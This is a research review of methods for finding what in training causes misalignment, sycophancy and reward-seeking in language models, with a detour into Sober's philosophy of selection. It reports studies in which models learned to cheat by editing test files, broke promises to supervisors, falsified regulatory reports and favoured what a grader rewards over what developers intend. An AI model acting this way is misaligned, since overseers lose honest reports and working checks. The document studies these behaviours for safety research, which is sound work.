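Concept ablation tests whether training can produce the behaviour without the state, while preventative steering tests whether training still produces the behaviour when something else already supplies the state.

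Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, removed a small set of directions from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. To find them, Nadaf compared the model's activations as it read the same answers after a system prompt that described the speaker as reckless and after one that described the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected who the model had been told was speaking. Nadaf found the directions before any fine-tuning on bad data, so they already existed in the original model.

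Ordinary fine-tuning on bad data made 27.7% of the model's answers misaligned, averaged over three seeds. When Nadaf removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the figure was 0.0%. Removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. Removing the original directions also made the answers more coherent, so incoherence doesn't explain the drop in misalignment.

But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in its training data, which makes the 0.0% much harder to interpret. The blocked directions may have carried bad behaviour from one subject to others, or the block may have prevented the model from learning anything from the bad examples. The comparison with random directions shows that the effect was specific to the chosen ones, but it doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Giving reckless advice may itself depend on a reckless persona.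 If so, blocking that persona could not remove the general behaviour without also removing the narrow one.

The result can also depend on where researchers apply the block. Nadaf removed the same directions from the gradients instead of the activations, and the misalignment rate barely changed (26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the block). The model could presumably still change its activations along those directions by adjusting its weights in other ways. A researcher who tried only this version might have concluded that the directions played no part in the misalignment.

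### Blocking misalignment while the model learns the task

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, point out that setting the size of each training step to zero would also prevent emergent misalignment. A convincing block has to leave other learning intact, so they tested methods on data with both a wanted trait and an unwanted one. In one of their nine experiments, they translated reckless advice about extreme sports into French. With a good method, the model would learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. On average, inoculation prompting and preventative steering gave the best trade-offs among the existing methods, and concept ablation did less well, though the uncertainty was large.

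Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, set themselves a harder task. They wanted a model to learn to give bad financial advice, as its training data taught, without becoming misaligned on other subjects. They used 20 sparse autoencoder features from Llama 3.1 8B, chosen by steering in much the same way as OpenAI's persona features. During fine-tuning, they added a penalty to the loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × sum of max(0, feature now − feature in the original model)²

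The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a feature has an activation of 1 in the original model and 3 in the model being trained, it adds (3 − 1)² = 4 to the sum. If its activation falls to 0.5, the feature adds nothing. For features that misalignment lowers, the penalty applies to decreases instead.

Without the penalty, 40% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned. A moderate penalty lowered this to 21% with almost no loss of coherence, and the model still gave bad financial advice about as often as before. A much stronger penalty lowered misalignment to 2.8% but made 12% of answers incoherent. Penalising random features, or those whose activity had changed most, had a smaller effect or none.

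The moderate penalty removed only about half of the misalignment, but it is better evidence about the cause. The model still learned its task, so a general failure to learn can't explain the reduction. Other kinds of bad data also acted through these features. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained on six subjects with a strong penalty on the same 20 features, misalignment fell by an average of 93%, while performance on the trained tasks fell by about 4%.

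This kind of penalty also avoids a problem with removing a direction entirely. A model may need a direction to learn a behaviour, even if training doesn't normally change how much the model uses that direction. Removing the direction would then prevent the behaviour even though the direction was only a background condition, like the oxygen a match needs to start a fire. The penalty leaves each feature at its original level and blocks only the change.

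### When the behaviour comes back

The results above come from one pass through the training data. With more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. It also returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept the later layers fixed, so its return did not require those layers to learn a way around the block. They then copied the original model's activations into the blocked layer as the retrained model wrote each token, and the misalignment disappeared. The behaviour therefore still depended on activations at that layer, although the 20 blocked features were no longer responsible for it.

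The model had most likely begun to use other features in the same layer. When the researchers repeated their search, they found new features that could cause misalignment. In a further experiment, blocking the old and new features together kept the rate of misalignment lower.

This resembles the example of the two stones and the bottle, where a back-up cause would have produced the effect if the first had failed. If training with the state blocked is short, the behaviour can seem to depend entirely on that state, even though longer training would have found another way to produce it. If training is long, the state can seem unimportant even when it accounted for nearly all of the effect in the original run. To explain what happened in a particular model, a researcher should block the state for as long as the original training lasted. A developer who wants to prevent the behaviour should also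 test longer training.

A block may also hide a behaviour instead of preventing it. Riché and colleagues' method attaches a small set of extra weights that already produce the unwanted trait, keeps them fixed during training and removes them afterwards. As a control, they attached weights for an unrelated trait, which should have had no effect. In several experiments, these weights also reduced the unwanted trait, though by less. Random weights did not reduce it.

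Riché and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to show the trait only when the extra weights were present. Preventative steering could have the same problem, because the model trains with an added direction and is then used without it. Steering with a random direction might not reveal this, so researchers should also try a direction for an unrelated trait. They could then test the finished model with and without the added direction, and on prompts that resemble the training data.

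### Discounting part of a reward

In preference training and reinforcement learning, the unwanted property may be in the reward. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, treat a reward as a combination of scores for separate concepts, such as helpfulness and flattery. On this view, the ideal result of training is

P(answer after training) ∝ P(answer before training) × *c*₁^(1/β) × *c*₂^(1/β) × …

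The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Each *c* is a score for how strongly the answer expresses one concept, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. Suppose two answers are equally probable at first and equally helpful, but one scores 0.9 for flattery and the other 0.3. Training makes the more flattering answer three times as probable as the other if β = 1, and nine times as probable if β = 0.5. If a developer could divide out the flattery score, the two answers would stay equally probable.

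The study compares four ways to discount a concept like this:

- Filtering removes the tokens that express the concept from the training data.
- Inoculation prompting asks for the concept during training.
- Activation steering adds the concept's direction during training, much like preventative steering.
- Reward shaping subtracts a score for the concept from the reward. The score can come from the model's own activations, such as how far they lie along the concept's direction.

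To test these methods, the researchers planted traits in the post-training of Llama 3.1 8B. The traits included cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence and a habit of working the word "goblin" into answers. They rewrote about 5% of the example answers to show the trait. For another 5% of prompts in the preference data, they wrote new pairs in which only the preferred answer showed the trait. Although only about one prompt in 20 carried the goblin habit, the trained model mentioned goblins in half of its answers on one set of tests.

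All four methods could reduce the planted traits. Filtering tokens was less reliable for broad traits such as formality, which run through a whole answer, than for mentions of goblins, which depend on particular words. Because the researchers had planted the traits and had a model trained on the original data for comparison, they knew what had caused them. OpenAI had no such comparison for the real goblin habit in its models.

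The formula assumes that the concepts are statistically independent, so it works worst for bundled properties. Bhalla and colleagues tested this with formatting habits that ordinary preference training strengthens, such as bold text, emoji, tables and long dashes. When they tried to discount one habit, the others often decreased too. A direction labelled "bold text" may therefore represent decorative formatting in general. If blocking that direction reduced some other behaviour, the developer couldn't conclude that bold text had caused the behaviour. Using sparse autoencoder features affected the other habits less, but it also reduced the targeted habit less.

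Sycophancy was harder to reduce. Bhalla and colleagues had found that ordinary preference data taught the model to go along with speculative ideas about physics. Their best method lowered this tendency on average, but not by a statistically significant amount. On a broader set of sycophancy tests, the model was already highly sycophantic before preference training. Reward shaping brought the rate back to roughly that level, and stronger shaping harmed other abilities without lowering the rate much further. They attribute this to the preference data containing too little information about sycophancy in general. A block during one stage of training also can't be expected to remove what an earlier stage taught.

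Steering during training can change how a direction affects the model's behaviour. In an experiment meant to strengthen refusals of harmful requests, researchers steered the model on the preferred answers during training. The refusal direction then had less effect on the model's behaviour, and finding a new direction in the trained model only partly solved the problem. Using the old direction to check whether a block worked may therefore give the wrong answer, so measuring the behaviour itself is safer.

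### Blocking a direction in the invented case

The developer could train on flattering and plain answers of the same length, with and without a penalty on changes along the direction for pleasing the user. A third version would penalise changes along a direction for an unrelated trait, such as formality. These are invented rates of accepted mistakes, measured after the developer has removed the penalties:

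| Training answers | No block | Pleasing direction blocked | Formality direction blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 40% | 14% | 38% |
| Plain | 10% | 9% | 10% |

Flattery raises the rate by 30 points without a block, by 5 points when the pleasing direction can't change, and by 28 points when the formality direction can't change. About 25 of the 30 points therefore depend on a change in the pleasing direction. If blocking that change had cut the rate for plain answers in the same proportion as the rate for flattering ones, from 10% to about 3.5%, it might only have made the model less agreeable in general.

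The developer should also count how often the blocked model praises people. If it still praises them as often as the flattering answers taught it to, it learned from those answers without learning to agree with mistakes. If the praise has disappeared too, the block may have stopped the model from learning flattery at all. The result would then support the claim that flattery caused the agreement, but give little evidence of how it did so.

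## When two properties never came apart in training

A developer can separate flattery from length by writing short, flattering answers. Other properties are harder to separate. If a scoring rule rewards helpful answers, a model that aims to help users and one that aims for a high score will give much the same answers throughout training, so nobody can tell from those answers which kind of model training produced. Philosophers of biology have argued about a similar problem, in which two traits always occur together but only one helps animals survive.

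### Selection of and selection for

Elliott Sober's book *The Nature of Selection* (1984) describes a toy that sorts balls by size. The balls fall through a series of discs with smaller and smaller holes, so only the smallest reach the bottom. All the smallest balls happen to be green. The toy therefore selects small green balls, but it selects them for their size, not their colour, because a small red ball would also have reached the bottom.

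*Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) distinguishes selection *of* a trait from selection *for* it in living things. There is selection of a trait if individuals with it are fitter on average than those without it, and selection for a trait if having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better. For example, hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. If animals with hearts replace animals without them, there has been selection of both pumping and thumping, but presumably selection for pumping only.

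*Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (Sober, 2010) mentions genetic hitchhiking, in which two genes that lie close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together. Selection for one gene can make the other common, even if the other is slightly harmful. Similarly, if a reward favoured flattery and flattering answers were longer, training could make a model's answers longer.

### Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's objection

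In *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini claimed that "natural selection cannot distinguish between coextensive phenotypic traits". Traits are coextensive if exactly the same organisms have them, as with pumping and thumping. Sober reconstructs their argument in four steps:

1. If there was selection for pumping but not for thumping, certain counterfactuals must be true. For example, if the two traits had come apart, pumping would have spread and thumping would not.
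2. Those counterfactuals can be true only if natural selection is an agent with intentions, or if there are laws about which traits are selected for.
3. Natural selection has no mind.
4. There are no such laws, because whether a trait helps depends so heavily on the circumstances.

They concluded that there is never selection for one of two coextensive traits without the other. They still accepted that ordinary experiments can separate causes. If whisky with ice makes you tipsy, you can try whisky without ice and then iced water to find out which ingredient is responsible. They also accepted that there is a fact about which of two correlated traits causes reproductive success, and denied only that natural selection could be sensitive to that fact.

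Sober replies that these positions don't fit together. "Selection for a trait" means that the trait causes reproductive success, so a fact about what causes reproductive success is also a fact about selection. Biologists can discover such facts much as the drinker does. If two genes always occur together in the wild, biologists can disable each gene separately in the laboratory, then both, and compare how well the animals do. Although the experimenters have minds, they are discovering causes in a mindless process.

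Sober also thinks evolutionary theory has the generalisations that are missing according to the argument. In a simplified version of Ronald Fisher's model of sex ratios, if mating is random, sons and daughters take equal resources to raise, and males are in the majority, there will be selection for producing daughters. Sober regards this as a mathematical truth. Either it counts as a law, which makes the fourth step false, or laws have to be empirical, in which case the second step is false because the model supports counterfactuals without being a law.

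Fodor's account of the toy also counts against the argument. In his version, the marbles that get through are round and red, and he accepted that the machine selects for roundness because its structure lets only round marbles through. Sober asks why mechanisms in nature couldn't determine which trait is selected for in the same way, and Fodor had no good answer. Fodor later denied that the book made the claim about coextensive traits, and said its main thesis was that there can be no theory of "selection for". That thesis is easier to defend if it means only that no single property makes every trait successful.

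Richard Goode and Paul Griffiths argued in 1995 that the way people use Sober's distinction can make two compatible descriptions look like rivals. Size and colour are rivals in the toy, because a small red ball would separate them. But if a frog's tongue helps it survive by catching flies, "selection for catching flies" and "selection for catching food" may both be correct. Choosing between them is a question of proportionality rather than hitchhiking.

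### What carries over to training

The scoring rule in reinforcement learning has the same role as the holes in the toy. Suppose every high-scoring answer in training was both long and flattering. The developer can still use the rule to score a short, flattering answer and a long, plain one, then compare the results. So there is a fact about which property raised the score, even if no training example had one property without the other, and that fact is usually easier to establish than the history of the heart.

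Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, quotes a definition that might fit a strategy, which is a computation within the AI that influences its actions. If two strategies produce the same answers to every training input, they earn the same rewards. Examining the scoring rule won't distinguish them, because it scores only the answers. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* draws the hopeful conclusion that developers may be able to influence a model's motivations without reducing its reward.

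Something else must then determine which strategy the model learns. One candidate is its starting weights. Suppose a very simple model's tendency to agree is

*w*₁ × (user sounds confident) + *w*₂ × (user sounds friendly)

where each bracket is 1 if the description is true and 0 if not. In training, every confident user was also friendly, and the model gets full reward when the total is 1. Any two weights that add up to 1 will do. If they start at 0.6 and 0, training has to add 0.4, and because the gradient is the same for both weights, they end at 0.8 and 0.2. If they start at 0 and 0.6, they end at 0.2 and 0.8. The two models behave identically throughout the training data, but with a confident, unfriendly user the first has a total of 0.8 and the second 0.2.

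Ease of learning matters too. Suppose both weights start at 0, but friendliness is more conspicuous, so its bracket is 2 instead of 1. Its weight then grows twice as fast, and each unit of that weight adds twice as much to the total. Training ends with a weight of 0.4 for friendliness and 0.2 for confidence, so friendliness contributes 0.8 of the total and confidence 0.2.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks. They tested the resulting agents in more than 250 unfamiliar environments and found that salient features drove how the agents generalised.

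An earlier stage of training may explain a model's strategy. The later reward explains why the model gives in to users, but if something in the pretraining text made the starting weights favour confidence, that text helps explain why it gives in to confident users in particular.

### The agent and the coin

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known example of two properties that always occurred together in training. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues described an agent trained to play a video game, with a reward for collecting a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end.

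The reward depended on touching the coin, but the trained agent's behaviour depended on where the level ended. Anyone could check the reward rule by moving the coin and seeing when the program gives the reward. The researchers found what the behaviour depended on by moving the coin and watching the agent. Someone who tried to infer the behaviour from the reward rule, or the reward rule from the behaviour, would have been wrong.

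Anyone making a causal claim about training needs to specify which property of training they mean. "The agent runs right because we rewarded it for collecting coins" is true in one sense, since without that reward the agent would not have learned to run right. But it leaves out that the coin was always at the right-hand end, which explains why the agent learned to run right rather than to look for coins. Researchers can change that property too, by placing the coin at random in some levels and training again.

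The remedy is less dependable when the two strategies are "do what the developers intend" and "do what the grader rewards", where the grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers. The developers could add tasks on which an earlier version of the grader would have rewarded the wrong thing, and correct the grader for those tasks. But a model that works out what the corrected grader rewards will still get a high score, so training will not discourage that strategy.

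### Teaching copies opposite beliefs

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the full paper on this work, presents a test for what the trained model responds to. The researchers call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, where a belief is information the model acts on. They change that information and see whether the behaviour changes.

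Telling a model the grader's preferences in a prompt doesn't work well, because capable models may recognise the test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 recognised it and wrote its code in the style that users preferred rather than the one the grader was said to reward. The researchers instead fine-tuned models on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers that presented the grader's preferences as fact. None of these documents showed an AI acting on the preferences, because a model trained on such examples might simply have imitated them.

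The first version of the experiment taught one preference at a time, and it failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European Union law required a certain style of code, inferred that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted the style. Its behaviour changed with its belief about the law, even though its aim was to please OpenAI's leadership. Similarly, a model that aims to help users might copy the grader's preference because it assumes users share it.

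The final version therefore sets two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the Python programming language, while users prefer loops. Another copy learns the reverse. The measure is

gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader rewards them) − (rate of comprehensions when users prefer them)

If the rates are 70% and 40%, the gap is 30 points in favour of the grader. A general tendency to use comprehensions would raise both rates, so it would largely cancel out of the gap. For most comparisons the researchers used log-odds instead of percentages, because a rate already close to 0% or 100% can't move much further in that direction.

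They tested every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, which they expected to matter least. They also used three coding-style choices with no right answer, so that a model's views about good code would matter less.

In a further experiment, the model had to choose between honesty and finishing a task. It had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then needed the tool to complete its work. The researchers tested two checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, from a training run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

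| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. The same pattern appeared in a second task, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports.

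Counting how often a model mentions its grader might not have revealed this change, because on another set of tests the two checkpoints reasoned openly about graders at nearly the same rate, in 30% to 32% of transcripts.

Researchers can also look for the strategy inside the model. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, where steering against an internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward during training. This is evidence that the model used the representation to earn reward, even in cases where its answers would have looked the same either way.

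### Checking the test

To check whether the test identifies the right authority, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models whose aims they knew. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, tasks in which the grader, users and the leadership wanted different things, and told it whose side to take. They kept the runs in which it took that side, removed the instruction, and rewrote the reasoning so that pleasing this authority looked like the model's own goal. They then trained the model on the edited runs. Doing this for each authority gave them three models, each trained to please a different one.

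On short Python tasks, the test identified the right authority for all three models. For example, the model trained to please the grader favoured the grader over the user by 81 points. But on the other three sets of tasks, the model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader on average. The researchers point out that the original model already favoured the grader and that the user-trained model had learned its aim least well. It had still moved towards users compared with the original. The change in the gap from the original model to the trained one is therefore better evidence than whether the trained model's gap is above or below zero.

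These models had learned their aims from a small amount of supervised fine-tuning. As with other model organisms, the test's success on them doesn't guarantee that it works on aims that develop during long reinforcement learning.

A more serious worry is that the documents change the model. Both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking in the early o3 checkpoint to well below its original rate. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty made the subject more prominent. Comparing the two copies removes this effect only if it is equally strong in both. If documents about a grader that rewards honesty were more convincing than documents about leaders who want it, the resulting difference between the copies would look like reward-seeking.

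Højmark and colleagues matched the documents for number, length, structure and tone, but they can't rule out other differences. They argue that such differences can't explain a change between checkpoints, since both checkpoints trained on the same documents. This is right if a difference affects both checkpoints equally, but the later one might have become more sensitive to it. Researchers could train further copies on the same kinds of document about an unrelated choice, then compare all the copies on a wide range of ordinary requests. This would help show what else the fine-tuning changed. Højmark and colleagues did not make that broad comparison.

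The late checkpoint's results do fit their interpretation well. Documents that said the grader rewards finishing the task left its rate of broken promises close to the original level, while documents that said the opposite cut the rate to 9%. One would expect this from a model that already acted as if finishing the task earned the reward.

### Did reinforcement learning cause the reward-seeking?

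Even a perfect test of this kind would show only what a model's behaviour depends on. Showing that reinforcement learning produced that dependence requires separate evidence, which for o3 is a trend over one training run.

The researchers tested four checkpoints, fine-tuning 36 copies of each to cover every pairing, style and direction. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader rose between the early and late checkpoints, whichever authority the grader was paired against. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on the short Python tasks and the promise task, but smaller and less consistent on two other sets.

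One alternative explanation is that later checkpoints learn more from the documents, or recall them more often because they reason for longer. The small gaps between the other authorities seem to rule this out, but they are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose that

gap = (how well the model absorbs the documents) × (weight it gives one authority − weight it gives the other)

and that the model gives the grader a weight of 0.5 and users and EU law 0.2 each. If absorption doubles from 0.5 to 1, the gap between grader and users doubles from 0.15 to 0.30, while the gap between users and EU law stays at 0. Better absorption alone would then produce the pattern in the results. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations separately, and found that none adequately accounted for the rise.

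Even if the rise is real, its timing doesn't show which property of training caused it. The experiment had no parallel run from the same early checkpoint with, for example, random rewards, and no repeat with another seed. Rewarding outcomes could plausibly have taught the model to attend to the grader, because that strategy works under almost any reward, but the data support only the narrower claim that reward-seeking increased during this run.

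Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, had trained two other models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks that they could pass by editing the test files, and both learned to cheat this way. On short Python tasks with comprehensions as the style, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 points before this training to 86 after it for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood's staff already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b took to reward-seeking more strongly, which mildly supports the measure.

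These results make it likely that the training increased reward-seeking, because the two versions of each model differ in little else. But they don't show that rewarding cheating was necessary. Reinforcement learning on the same tasks might have had a similar effect if the models had been unable to edit the test files. A matched control to test this would be a version trained with those files locked.

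The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (December 2026) reported trying to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect did not appear. Olmo's training may lack whatever caused the increase in o3, or the documents may not have worked on Olmo. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret.

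### A theory of which traits spread

If rewards select among strategies somewhat as nature selects among animals, similar mathematics may describe both. Biologists use the replicator equation:

change in a strategy's share = share × (its score − average score)

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that some reinforcement learning rules follow this equation in the limit of very small steps.

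The equation makes the earlier point about starting weights precise. If two strategies always earn the same score, their shares grow or shrink by the same proportion, so the ratio between them never changes. Suppose a model helps users for their own sake in 30% of its attempts, tries to please the grader in 1%, and does something that scores lower in the remaining 69%. Once training has eliminated the lower-scoring behaviour, the model will help users for their own sake in about 97% of attempts and try to please the grader in about 3%. If the starting shares of those two strategies were reversed, it would try to please the grader in about 97%.

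A small difference in score can eventually overturn this. If the grader makes occasional mistakes, so that pleasing it scores 0.92 and helping users scores 0.90, the logarithm of the ratio changes by 0.02 per unit of training time. The logarithm of 30 is about 3.4, so the two strategies would be equally common after about 170 units. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* covers the effect of the starting point in more detail, including "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which a strategy becomes more common because it is already common.

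For a trait that a share *p* of answers have, the replicator equation becomes

change in *p* = *p* × (1 − *p*) × (average score with the trait − average score without it)

If 20% of answers are flattering and they score 0.7 on average, against 0.5 for the rest, the share of flattering answers grows at a rate of 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points per unit of time. Because the formula uses only average scores, the rate would be the same if the scoring rule favoured length and flattering answers happened to be longer. In Sober's terms, the formula describes selection of flattery. To find out whether there was also selection for flattery, meaning that flattery itself raised the scores, the developer still has to score edited answers.

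A training step that makes one answer more probable also changes the probability of others, so a language model is not a population of separate strategies. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation of similar form for reinforcement learning of language models. In this equation, the growth in one answer's probability depends on a weighted sum over other answers, including answers to other prompts, plus terms for chance. A habit can therefore spread to settings where nothing rewarded it, as OpenAI believes its models' habit of mentioning goblins did.

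Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework meant to measure the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Researchers could then test arguments about these pressures instead of relying on intuition. The team checked the framework against several models and kinds of reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

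Running to the right earns a reward only in games where the coin is on the right, so a model trained on many games gets little practice at it. Working out what the grader rewards can earn reward in every task, so every task strengthens it. *Physics of RL* found that in a toy model, reward-seeking could come to dominate even from a very low starting probability if the training was varied enough. The boundary between the conditions where it dominated and those where it didn't was nearly a straight line when starting probability and variety were both plotted on logarithmic scales, so dividing the starting probability by some factor could be offset by multiplying the variety by a corresponding factor. If a tenfold drop in probability needed three times the variety, a hundredfold drop would need nine times.

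Developers can test this prediction because they can change how varied the training tasks are. They could train copies of one model for the same number of steps, some on 10 kinds of task and others on 1,000, with several seeds for each, and then give every copy the contrastive belief test. If the copies with more varied training sided with the grader more often, and not just because they had absorbed the documents better, variety would be a cause of reward-seeking in that model.
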